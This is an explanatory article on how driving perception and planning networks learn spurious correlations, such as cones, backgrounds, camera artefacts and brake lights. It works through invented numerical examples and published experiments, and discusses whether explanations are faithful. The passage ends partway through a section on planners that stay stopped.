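# Spurious correlations and unpredictable errors in driving perception, and the limits of explanation methods

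## How a driving system learns to see, and what a spurious correlation is

An automated driving system is software that uses data from a car's sensors to determine how the car should steer, brake and accelerate. Developers write little of the code that interprets the road by hand. Instead, they train neural networks on recordings of real driving. Neural networks are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network trained this way can come to rely on a link that holds throughout the recordings more or less by accident, and then make errors on the road when the link no longer holds. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation. They have also developed explanation methods, which are meant to show what a network's output depends on, partly in the hope of finding spurious correlations before they cause errors on the road.

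A single camera frame can introduce most of the ideas involved. It shows a road worker standing at the edge of the lane, next to a row of orange cones.

### One frame, three designs

In a modular system, the frame passes through a chain of separate components. The perception model first turns sensor data into a description of the scene. Its detector draws a box around the worker and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker matches the box to boxes from earlier frames, which gives the worker's speed and direction. In the sequence that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes, a prediction module then forecasts where everyone nearby will move over the next several seconds. The planner uses the forecast to choose the car's path, and a control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

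Engineers like this arrangement because they can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If the car passes too close to the worker, they can check whether the box was missing, or whether it was there and the planner left too little room. The drawback is that an error in one stage affects the stages after it. If the detector labels the worker as another cone, the prediction module forecasts an object that will never move, and the planner leaves only as much room as a cone needs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes perception errors as growing as they pass through the later stages.

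An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. It takes in the frame as pixels, passes them through many layers of internal numbers, and outputs a path that bends around the worker. No intermediate step has to identify the worker as a road worker. Training adjusts all the layers together, so an error in the final path changes even the layers that first process the pixels. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider this the main advantage, because the network can learn whatever internal description serves driving as a whole. But an engineer looking for the source of a bad path has far less to inspect.

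The two designs can overlap, despite their names. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network with distinct modules can also be trained this way.

A vision-language-action model, or driving VLA, produces text about the scene as well as a path. Hu and colleagues write the general design as a = H(F(x)). The input x combines camera images, any instructions in words, and ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path. F, a vision-language model like those behind chatbots that accept pictures, condenses the input into an internal representation. H, the action head, converts that representation into a driving action a.

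Alpamayo, a family of open driving VLAs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one example. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the largest version takes four recent frames from each camera and the car's recent motion, and generates a written reason for the manoeuvre. For the roadworks frame, the text might be "keep left, because a worker is standing at the lane edge". A separate component with 2.3 billion parameters then uses the model's internal representation to generate the path, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart that cover the next 6.4 seconds. Different parts of the model therefore produce the text and the path, which matters when people treat the text as an explanation of the path.

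All three designs were in use in 2026, often in combination. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that modular systems remain widespread in industry. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024. The update that began reaching customers in November 2026 still has an "end-to-end driving network" at its core, according to the release notes quoted in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). The Chinese carmaker XPENG began rolling out its second-generation VLA across its range in September (Gasgoo, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0*, 2026).

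Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. One component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions, a vision-language model handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder turns the output of both into a path, which a separate validation layer checks. Waymo doesn't rely on the vision-language model alone because, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), such models are too slow for real-time control and too poor at spatial reasoning. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA takes a similar approach, running what NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack in parallel with the end-to-end one.

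The biggest models run in data centres rather than in the car. Alpamayo's largest version has 34 billion parameters, and developers use it as a "teacher", training a much smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes this step, called distillation, as the almost universal answer to the limits of on-board computers. The student can presumably learn the teacher's mistakes as well.

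### What training minimises

A detector learns by supervised training. People, or other software, label each recorded frame with the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on average. For N frames x₁ … x_N with labels y₁ … y_N, the quantity to minimise is

(1/N) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for frame i, and L, the loss, is a number that grows with the mismatch between output and label.

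End-to-end planners are usually first trained the same way, with a human driver's path or control inputs as the labels. This is called imitation learning. It has its own version of the spurious correlation problem, called causal confusion, in which a planner relies on something that accompanied the driver's action but did not cause it. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second phase, reinforcement learning, which scores the model on outcomes such as safety margins and smoothness instead of its resemblance to a human driver.

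The formula does not depend on why a feature occurs with a label. Using any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label lowers the average, whether the pattern is part of the object or only tends to appear beside it.

In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 labelled frames, and 1,000 of them contain a road worker. Cones appear in 950 of those 1,000 frames and in only 100 of the other 9,000. A detector that reported a worker whenever it found cones would miss 50 workers and raise 100 false alarms, an error rate of 1.5 per cent. A detector that examined each person's posture, clothing and tools might get 200 frames wrong, or 2 per cent, because many workers are far away or half hidden behind a van. If these were the only two options, minimising the average error would select the detector that looks only for cones and ignores people.

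Real networks combine many features, and combining cones with human figures would work better than using either one alone. But cones still raise the score, so a worker without cones gets a lower score than the same worker with them, and that score may fall below the threshold at which the system reports anything.

A network can do well on its training frames by memorising them, so developers hold some frames back as a test set. The network never trains on these frames, and its error on them estimates how it will do on new ones. This estimate assumes that the training frames, the test frames and the frames the car will meet on the road are all drawn from the same pool. Randomly splitting one collection of recordings ensures this for the training and test frames, but not for those on the road. If cones accompany 95 per cent of workers in the whole collection, they accompany about 95 per cent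 of workers in the test set too, and the cone detector's error is again close to 1.5 per cent.

### When the link breaks

The four terms that the rest of the subject depends on all fit the roadworks frame.

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data even though the feature doesn't make the answer right. For example, cones tend to appear near road workers in the training data, but standing next to a cone doesn't make a passer-by a road worker.

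The cones and the workers appear together because of a *confounder*, a common cause of two things. The roadworks are the confounder here because they bring both the cones and the workers, neither of which causes the other.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious correlation, such as inferring that a worker is present because there are traffic cones. Spurious correlations are properties of the data, and a particular model may not use many of them, so auditing the data alone cannot show which shortcuts the model has learned.

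*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. After a storm, for example, repair crews may start work before anyone has put out cones. Suppose that half of the 1,000 workers now have no cones near them, and nothing else changes. The cone detector misses 500 workers and still raises 100 false alarms, so its error rate rises from 1.5 to 6 per cent. The share of workers it misses rises from one in twenty to one in two. If workers are no harder to make out after a storm, the detector that examines the figure stays at 2 per cent, because it does not rely on the cone shortcut.

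Researchers disagree about how exposed today's driving models are to such shifts. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that large end-to-end models handle new situations better because their training data covers far more situations. Hu and colleagues describe models that go straight from images to actions as sensitive to distribution shift and fragile in rare scenes. Both views can be right, because a bigger fleet will record more crews without cones, which weakens the correlation, but as long as most crews put cones out, using cones as a cue still lowers a model's average error.

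### Three kinds of error, and what "unpredictable" means

A missed worker can have quite different causes, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Random noise is the most familiar cause of perception errors. Glare, a raindrop on the lens or a blurred exposure spoils one frame, but the next frame, a fraction of a second later, is fine. Tracking objects across frames smooths out many of these errors, and a second type of sensor helps with some of the rest.

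When a detector fails on a rare object, the cause is a lack of data. A detector trained on only a handful of examples of workers on rope ladders has had little chance to learn what they look like, and more recordings of them should help.

Reliance on the wrong feature is different from both. The frame may be sharp and the worker ordinary, with thousands of similar figures in the training data. The detector misses this worker because the cones are absent, and tracking cannot correct the error because they are absent from the following frames too. More recordings of the usual kind do not help much, since they contain the same link between workers and cones. In practice this category overlaps with lack of data, because workers without cones are uncommon in the recordings. It still differs in that the image contained everything needed to recognise the worker, and the training data had ample material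 for learning to do so.

Errors of this last kind are often called unpredictable, in the fairly narrow sense that the overall error rate may be known while the particular inputs that cause errors are not. If the cone detector makes 150 errors on 10,000 independent test frames, engineers can estimate its true error rate on such frames as 1.5 per cent, give or take about a quarter of a percentage point. But they can't tell from this estimate that the missed workers are the ones without cones. The same frame will normally produce the same mistake every time, so the errors are not random, and an engineer who knew about the cones could say in advance which frames would fail.

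*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) relays a list of safety problems with machine learning in cars. One is that nobody can be sure a measured error rate is reliable in practice. Another is that separate training runs on the same data can give different results, so a team that retrains its detector cannot assume the new version will fail in the same places as the old one.

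### Faithful and plausible explanations

An obvious way to find out which feature a model relies on is to ask for an explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's decision, produced by a separate method after training. One common form is the saliency map, which scores each part of an image by its estimated influence on the output. A VLA generates its written reasons itself while driving, so they are not post hoc in this strict sense, but they raise the same question of whether an explanation shows which feature the model relies on.

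An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation only has to sound right to the reader. Suppose the car slows down in the roadworks frame and the accompanying text gives the worker as the reason. The text is plausible because there is a worker, and slowing down for one is sensible. But if the model slowed because of the cones, the text is unfaithful and could mislead an engineer looking for exactly this fault into thinking it was absent. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the core risk of descriptive text in driving models, since the text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action.

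A counterfactual test might settle the matter, though a closer reading of the explanation will not. Such a test changes one thing in the input or the model and measures how the output changes. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which erasing a pedestrian from a scene switches a driving model's output from "Stop" to "Go", which is good evidence that the pedestrian was the reason for stopping. For the roadworks frame, the same test would erase the cones and leave the worker in place. If the car no longer slows down, the worker's presence was not enough to make it slow, whatever reason the explanation gave.

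## How surroundings and image artefacts become shortcuts for recognising objects

Even a network that combines every cue it has in the best possible way can make the same mistake as the cone detector in the roadworks example, which could use only one cue.

### An example with two cues

In another invented example, a developer trains a classifier to decide whether an image contains a pedestrian. Half of the training images do. A crosswalk is visible in 95 per cent of the pedestrian images and 5 per cent of the others. The classifier can also use body shape, but it identifies this correctly in only 90 per cent of images of either kind, because some people are far away or half hidden and some signposts look like people. Within each kind the two cues are independent, so a body at a crosswalk is no easier to make out than one elsewhere.

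The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds. A cue's log-odds are the natural logarithm of how many times more often it appears with a pedestrian than without one. For the crosswalk that is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and for body shape it is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. In this example, an absent cue subtracts the amount its presence would add. If the total is above zero, a pedestrian is more likely than not.

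| Crosswalk | Body shape | Total log-odds | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | person | 5.14 | 99.4% |
| visible | no person | 0.75 | 68% |
| not visible | person | −0.75 | 32% |
| not visible | no person | −5.14 | 0.6% |

When the crosswalk and body shape point to different answers, the classifier follows the crosswalk. Body shape affects its confidence but never changes its answer, so it reports a pedestrian whenever there is a crosswalk and misses every pedestrian away from one, including the nine in ten whose body shape it detected correctly. It still scores 95 per cent on a test set with the same proportions as the training data, and no other rule based on these two cues scores higher.

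The developer could lower the threshold and treat any probability above 30 per cent as a pedestrian. That would recover those nine in ten, but false alarms would rise from 5 to 14.5 per cent of pedestrian-free images. A developer who knows only the 95 per cent score has no particular reason to change the threshold.

Reading body shape more accurately would also help. If the classifier read it correctly in 97 per cent of images, the log-odds for that cue would be 3.48, and the classifier would follow body shape whenever it conflicted with the crosswalk cue. This would happen even though crosswalks and pedestrians were as strongly correlated as before.

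### Why training favours easy features

In the example, both cues are given, but a real network has to learn to detect each of them from pixels. Crosswalk stripes are probably much easier to learn than people because they have high contrast and look similar everywhere, while a person may be crouching at the kerb or bending over a pushchair.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described reliance on such substitutes as *shortcut learning*. A related idea is *simplicity bias*, which means that neural networks tend to favour features that are simple to learn. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), summarising earlier work by Shah and colleagues, reports that networks rely more on a simple spurious feature than on a more informative but more complex one. So a network might rely on the crosswalk even if body shape were the more reliable cue.

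Part of the reason is how training works. With the usual loss for classifiers, each image pushes on the network's parameters in proportion to the gap between the output and the label. At the start, the classifier gives every image a probability of 50 per cent, so every image pushes equally hard. If it learns the crosswalk first, it then gives 95 per cent to images with a crosswalk and 5 per cent to the rest, which is nearly right for most of them. The total push towards using body shape falls to about a fifth of its initial strength, and half of what remains comes from the 5 per cent of images that break the pattern. A simple model trained for long enough would still arrive at the weights in the table, but a large network can instead reduce the remaining error by memorising the exceptions one by one.

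Developers can also create shortcuts by merging datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analysed this for robot arms, whose training data come from many separate laboratories. They consider two equally large collections that have no settings in common, and two factors that are unrelated within each collection, such as the task and the camera's viewpoint. In the merged data, the strength of the link between the factors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

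4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the collections, measured as the sum of four entropies in bits (one for each factor in each collection). If each laboratory films a single task from a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If both factors take eight equally common values in each laboratory, every entropy is 3 bits, C is 12, and the link weakens to 0.25.

Xing and colleagues also produced the effect in a real robot. They trained it on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

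The same thing could happen with driving data. Suppose one fleet records busy city centres with one camera model and another records motorways with a different one. Within each collection, the camera model never varies, so it can't correlate with pedestrians, but in the merged data it predicts whether there are pedestrians.

### Erasing cars and swapping backgrounds

Researchers have measured how much networks rely on surroundings mainly by editing photographs. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) studied segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. They erased one object at a time, used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background, and checked whether the labels in the rest of the picture changed. Erasing a car noticeably changed the segmentation of the road in 21 per cent of cases and of the sidewalk in 22 per cent.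 Road and sidewalk are both flat grey surfaces, and the network apparently used cars to tell them apart.

The editing itself could have confused the network, so Shetty and colleagues also filled a hole of the same shape elsewhere in a picture and left the object in place. In the example they show, the segmentation hardly changed. The network also segmented sidewalks less accurately in unedited photographs without cars. The overlap between predicted and true sidewalk regions, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without them. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, so the erasure experiment is better evidence. The images came from a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, so the percentages do not apply to driving systems, but Shetty and colleagues warned that this dependence on surrounding objects could be catastrophic in a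 self-driving car.

Their image classifier for computer mice was a starker case. It had a good average precision, 0.88 out of 1, but in more than 90 per cent of cases it gave a higher score to a picture with the mouse erased than to at least one version that kept the mouse but lacked some other object.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

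Their main measurement compares two sets of composite images. In one set, each object sits on a background taken from another image of its own class. In the other, the background comes from a random class. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. It was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. (Training on the randomly paired images nearly removed it.)

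Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, and random backgrounds cause far fewer errors.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A person looking at those composites could guess that the background mattered. But cameras and image software leave traces in the pixels that people rarely notice, and networks can use those too.

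In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They trained simple classifiers on those numbers to detect how each image was made. For encoders trained on pictures with captions, the classifiers could identify the level of compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80 per cent accuracy. To test for traces of the camera, they masked the central 95 per cent of each photograph, which left almost no content to recognise. With every caption-trained encoder, a classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

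To test whether information about the camera affects an encoder's results, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each encoder to match the two photographs. All the encoders did worse when the wrong candidates were taken with the same type of camera as the query photograph. Accuracy could fall from nearly perfect to below 85 per cent, because the encoder sometimes judged a photograph of a different object taken with the same type of camera to be more similar to the query than a photograph of the same object taken with the other type.

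*Invisible Shortcuts* traces this to the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a trace of the lens helps slightly to predict the caption. To show that such links cause the reliance, Stojnić and colleagues created one. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of training images that used their class's setting.

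As the share rose, the networks' features carried more information about compression. Their accuracy eventually dropped on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same assignment. Networks that use an artefact as a shortcut therefore score higher when the test set shares that artefact with the training data. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated.

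Neither study tested a driving system. A fleet with identical cameras offers less of this kind of signal, but the two merged fleets in the earlier example would offer plenty. If a network had learned to associate one camera's traces with pedestrians, changing the camera or compression software would cause a distribution shift that nobody could see in the images.

### Whether larger networks are a cure

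Two studies from 2020 seem to disagree about whether better networks rely more or less on backgrounds. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) reports that more powerful networks are more influenced by backgrounds, while *Noise or Signal* reports that more accurate networks depend on them less.

The two main findings use different measures. Sehwag and colleagues covered the object in each of 31,801 ImageNet photographs with a white patch and counted how often 32 networks still named it. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. A small network that scored 74.3 per cent on the unedited photographs named 0.89 per cent of the hidden objects, and a much larger one that scored 87.4 per cent named 5.88 per cent. Some of the increase may come from incomplete patches, which might leave a few ants visible in a picture of many, because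 a stronger network would also be better at spotting those. Even so, the test shows how well a network can recognise an object from the background alone, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when the object is visible but the background is misleading.

In both studies, more accurate networks recognised more objects from the background alone but lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The least accurate got 15.7 per cent right from backgrounds alone and lost 13.6 percentage points to misleading backgrounds. The most accurate got 20.6 per cent right from backgrounds alone but lost only 7.8 points. Sehwag and colleagues also found that stronger networks lost less accuracy when the background changed. In the pedestrian example, a stronger network uses both the crosswalk and the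 body better, and its better use of the body helps it get more cases right when the two conflict. The loss of accuracy is the more relevant measure for safety, and even the stronger networks still lost some.

More data of the same kind did little to reduce models' reliance on backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues varied training set size by a factor of sixteen, larger sets raised accuracy on every test, but the accuracy gap between images with matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same.

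Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from typical to very unlikely, and tested 35 networks on more than 950,000 of these composite images. Every network lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 points between the most typical and the least likely backgrounds. The average loss was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the size and position of the objects and the difficulty of each cut-out and background. On a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with roads, rooms or other human surroundings, accuracy rose with the mismatch instead.

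Different networks also tend to have trouble with the same combinations of object and background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, split 40 classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63 to 89 per cent, into two halves. Li used one half to find the worst way of assigning eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object, then tested classifiers from the other half on new photographs. Their average accuracy was 43.7 per cent with that assignment, against 50.3 per cent with random ones. Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the difference. A developer who adds a second network as a cross-check therefore can't assume that the two will make independent mistakes.

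These studies used classifiers, which name one object per image. A driving system needs a detector, which also has to find the objects. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors on photographs of single objects with the background replaced by another natural scene. Depending on the detector, missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent and false alarms fell by 33 to 61 per cent. Average precision, the usual summary score, kept 78 to 93 per cent of its original value, so a developer who looked only at that score would underestimate the change. The detectors did not find most of the missed objects even at low confidence, and seem not to have proposed them as candidates at all. If so, lowering the threshold, as in the pedestrian example, would recover few of them.

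Models that combine images with language have the same weakness. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether a given object was in a picture. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised fire hydrants 96 per cent of the time in street scenes and 83 per cent of the time in unusual places such as warehouses. It was seven times as likely to report a hydrant that wasn't there when the picture showed a street. Across a standard set of everyday objects, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 88.0 to 67.6 per cent when a feature that typically accompanies the object was missing. For each object, they chose the feature with the largest effect, so the 20-point drop is close to a worst case. All five models they tested showed the problem, and warning a model about the feature in the prompt made no meaningful difference. But these models are small or old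 by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models may do better.

Scale seems to help such models somewhat. *NearID* (2026) compares three sizes of one vision-language model and concludes that the larger ones partly learn to discount backgrounds but can still confuse similar objects in matching surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and their captions, are more accurate but still make many errors caused by the background. Versions trained on more carefully selected data relied less on backgrounds, which suggests that data selection matters as much as model size.

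### When context is good evidence

Making a network ignore surroundings altogether would throw away useful information. In the pedestrian example, a classifier that used body shape alone would have an error rate of 10 per cent on matching data, instead of 5. Bersch and colleagues found that real networks lose 12 to 16 points of accuracy when objects appear on a plain background. People use context too, and Xiao and colleagues point out that it may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted. At dusk, a distant pedestrian may be only a few dark pixels in the image, and their position on a crosswalk is a good reason to treat them as a person.

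Some dependence on context is also harmless. Shetty and colleagues found that erasing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in half the cases, often to "trash can". An empty pot looks rather like a trash can, so a person might hesitate over the label too.

The pedestrian example treated body shape as equally reliable in every image, but an ideal classifier would give it more weight in clearer images. In a sharp, close image, it might read body shape correctly 99 per cent of the time, giving log-odds of 4.60, enough to outweigh a missing crosswalk. In a dark image where it was right only 70 per cent of the time, the log-odds would be 0.85, and the crosswalk's presence or absence should determine the result. Context becomes dangerous when it overrides a clear view of the object. The experiments with swapped backgrounds are therefore informative because they keep the object in full view,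 although some of the lost accuracy may occur because pasted images look odd.

### Why the data alone cannot mark a correlation as spurious

If a spurious correlation holds throughout a dataset, software cannot identify it as spurious from the data alone.

Suppose a developer has a dataset in which every image contains either both a pedestrian and a crosswalk, labelled 1, or neither, labelled 0. The developer wants a pedestrian detector, so the crosswalk is the spurious feature. For a second developer who wants to train a crosswalk detector on the same images and labels, the spurious feature is the pedestrian. Any procedure that examines only the data must give both developers the same answer about which feature is spurious, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. The data don't record which object the label is supposed to indicate.

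Xing and colleagues use a definition of shortcut learning that has the same consequence, because it depends on which factors causally influence the right answer. Frequencies in a dataset can show that two factors occur together, but not which one influences the right answer.

Exceptions in the data may do little to prevent a shortcut. In the original pedestrian example, 5 per cent of pedestrians are away from a crosswalk. But a procedure that kept only the better predictor would still keep the crosswalk, which is right 95 per cent of the time, and discard body shape, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

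Comparing data from different places is more promising. If crosswalks accompany 95 per cent of pedestrians in one city and 60 per cent in another, while body shape is equally reliable in both, the crosswalk is more likely to be the spurious cue. Images alone are not enough for this comparison, because someone has to record where each one came from and decide which differences between places matter. The comparison can also mislead, since heavy winter clothing in one city could make body shape the less stable cue. It would also miss a spurious link that is equally strong in every city.

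A developer can supply the missing knowledge about a feature they can name, such as the fact that a crosswalk is not part of a pedestrian. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) proposes a test based on this kind of judgement, which compares a detector's accuracy on emergency vehicles with and without buildings or people in the scene. The traces a camera leaves in an image are harder to deal with because few people would think to test for them. Whether these traces are spurious also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression were better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs, a task for which such traces are legitimate evidence.

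## How driving planners come to follow the wrong cause

A planner can learn the same kinds of shortcuts as a detector, such as slowing for cones instead of workers. Its input also contains traces of what the human driver was already doing, which create spurious correlations that a detector mostly doesn't face. The car's speed, its recent path and even a dashboard light help predict the driver's next action, even if they aren't the reason for it.

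Most end-to-end planners start with imitation learning, which is like training a detector but with the driver's action as the label. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) defines each training example as the sensor data, a navigation command such as "take the next left", and the expert driver's action. None of these represents why the driver acted. If a driver brakes because a child steps off the kerb while a bus waits across the road, the example contains the braking, the child and the bus, but doesn't mark the child as the cause.

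A planner also differs from a detector in that its output affects the next frame. During training, every frame comes from a situation that the human driver's actions led to. On the road, the planner's own actions lead to the situations it encounters, so a planner that drives even slightly differently from the human creates its own distribution shift.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's input images show the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both models reach a low error on the recordings, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

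A made-up example shows why training would favour such a rule. Suppose a driver brakes 20 times, for three seconds each, during ten minutes of driving recorded at ten frames a second. The recording has 6,000 frames, 600 of them with braking. If the light comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in two frames each time the driver brakes. That makes 40 wrong frames in total, so the rule is right in 99.3 per cent of frames. A small lamp that is always in the same place is also much easier to learn to recognise than pedestrians, red signals and slowing traffic.

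Once model A is driving, the light is off, so the model doesn't brake and the light stays off, even if a pedestrian steps into the road. Half of the 40 wrong frames were the ones that matter most, in which the driver began to brake. Testing on held-out recordings would not expose the fault, because the driver's braking controls the light there too.

### Why extra input can make driving worse

Covering the dashboard improves the driving even though it removes information. To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five standard control tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In the games, they printed a small number on the screen that encoded the last move. The comparison networks had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but without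 the added input.

All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to perform the tasks themselves, those with the hint either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the network with the hint played worse than the one without it, even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It compared two planners that were identical except that only one received the car's past positions.

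| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot, so that row alone is weak evidence. But all three driving measures point in the same direction, opposite to the prediction error.

The past positions are useful information, and a good driver would use them. They become harmful because training selects a rule by its error on recordings, and past positions allow a rule that does very well on recordings but fails once the planner's actions replace the driver's. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds a second reason: the more variables a planner observes, the more thinly the training data cover their combinations, so the car is more likely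 to end up in one that the data barely contain.

Statistics on the recordings don't reliably identify the real causes either. In the hill-climbing task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, which was not a cause, carried 0.65. After they accounted for the preceding moment, all three fell below 0.03 bits, and a standard test for causes would have rejected them all.

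### Seeing a wall and building a wall

The brake light and the cones have the same structure, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, draw as a diagram with three arrows:

C → S, C → Y, S → Y

C is the scene context, which includes weather, road layout, traffic density and biases in how the data were collected. S is the scene as the planner perceives it, and Y is the plan. A developer wants the planner to learn the arrow from S to Y, since what is on the road should affect where the car goes. But C is a confounder. It affects both S and Y, so they are correlated even where S has no influence on Y.

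Guo and colleagues mention a planner that slows near a particular building façade because drivers in the recordings often slowed there. Suppose, in a similar case, that 20 per cent of frames come from streets near schools. Drivers slow in 60 per cent of those frames and in 10 per cent of the rest. A brick wall is visible in 80 per cent of the school frames and 10 per cent of the others, and drivers ignore it.

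Drivers slow in 43 per cent of the frames with a wall, because two thirds of those frames are near schools. They slow in 13 per cent of the frames without a wall. These are values of P(Y | S), the probability of slowing given that one *sees* a wall or sees none. A planner that imitates the recordings will learn these probabilities if it has no better clue that a school is nearby.

The other quantity, P(Y | do(S)), is the probability of slowing if someone *builds* a wall, or knocks one down, without changing anything else. The "do" means that S gets its value from outside, so the arrow from C to S no longer operates. If C covers everything that confounds the two, the recordings are enough to calculate it, with what statisticians call the adjustment formula:

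P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) · P(C = c)

The formula averages how often drivers slow in each context, weighting each context by how common it is overall. With a wall, that gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent. The sum is the same without one, so the wall has no effect. The ordinary P(Y | S) instead weights each context by how common it is *among frames with a wall*, so the effect of schools appears as an effect of the wall.

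In the brake-light example, the confounder is the preceding moment, when the pedestrian was already in the road and the driver's foot was already on the brake. The intervention do(light on) means switching the lamp on by hand. This would not change what the driver does, so the lamp is not a cause of braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have found the right causes.

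The formula is harder to apply to real driving because the data must include C and cover each context both with and without the feature. If every school had a brick wall and no other street did, the formula could not separate the wall's effect from the school's. Guo and colleagues therefore use knowledge from outside the data, relying on physics to judge whether an object could affect the car.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, agree that causal confusion is the biggest reason imitation planners drive badly in simulation, but argue that it comes mainly from noise in the human paths used as labels. Drivers drift from the lane centre out of habit or through small steering errors, and a planner trained to reproduce those deviations may learn to associate them with whatever was in view.

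### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found a problem similar to the brake light one in a planner that doesn't see the dashboard. They gave the planner the car's current speed, because without it a planner can't learn whether to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. But a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames at zero speed, and the driver accelerates in only about one of them. A planner that learns the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" from these frames will stop at the light and may never leave. They call this the *inertia problem*.

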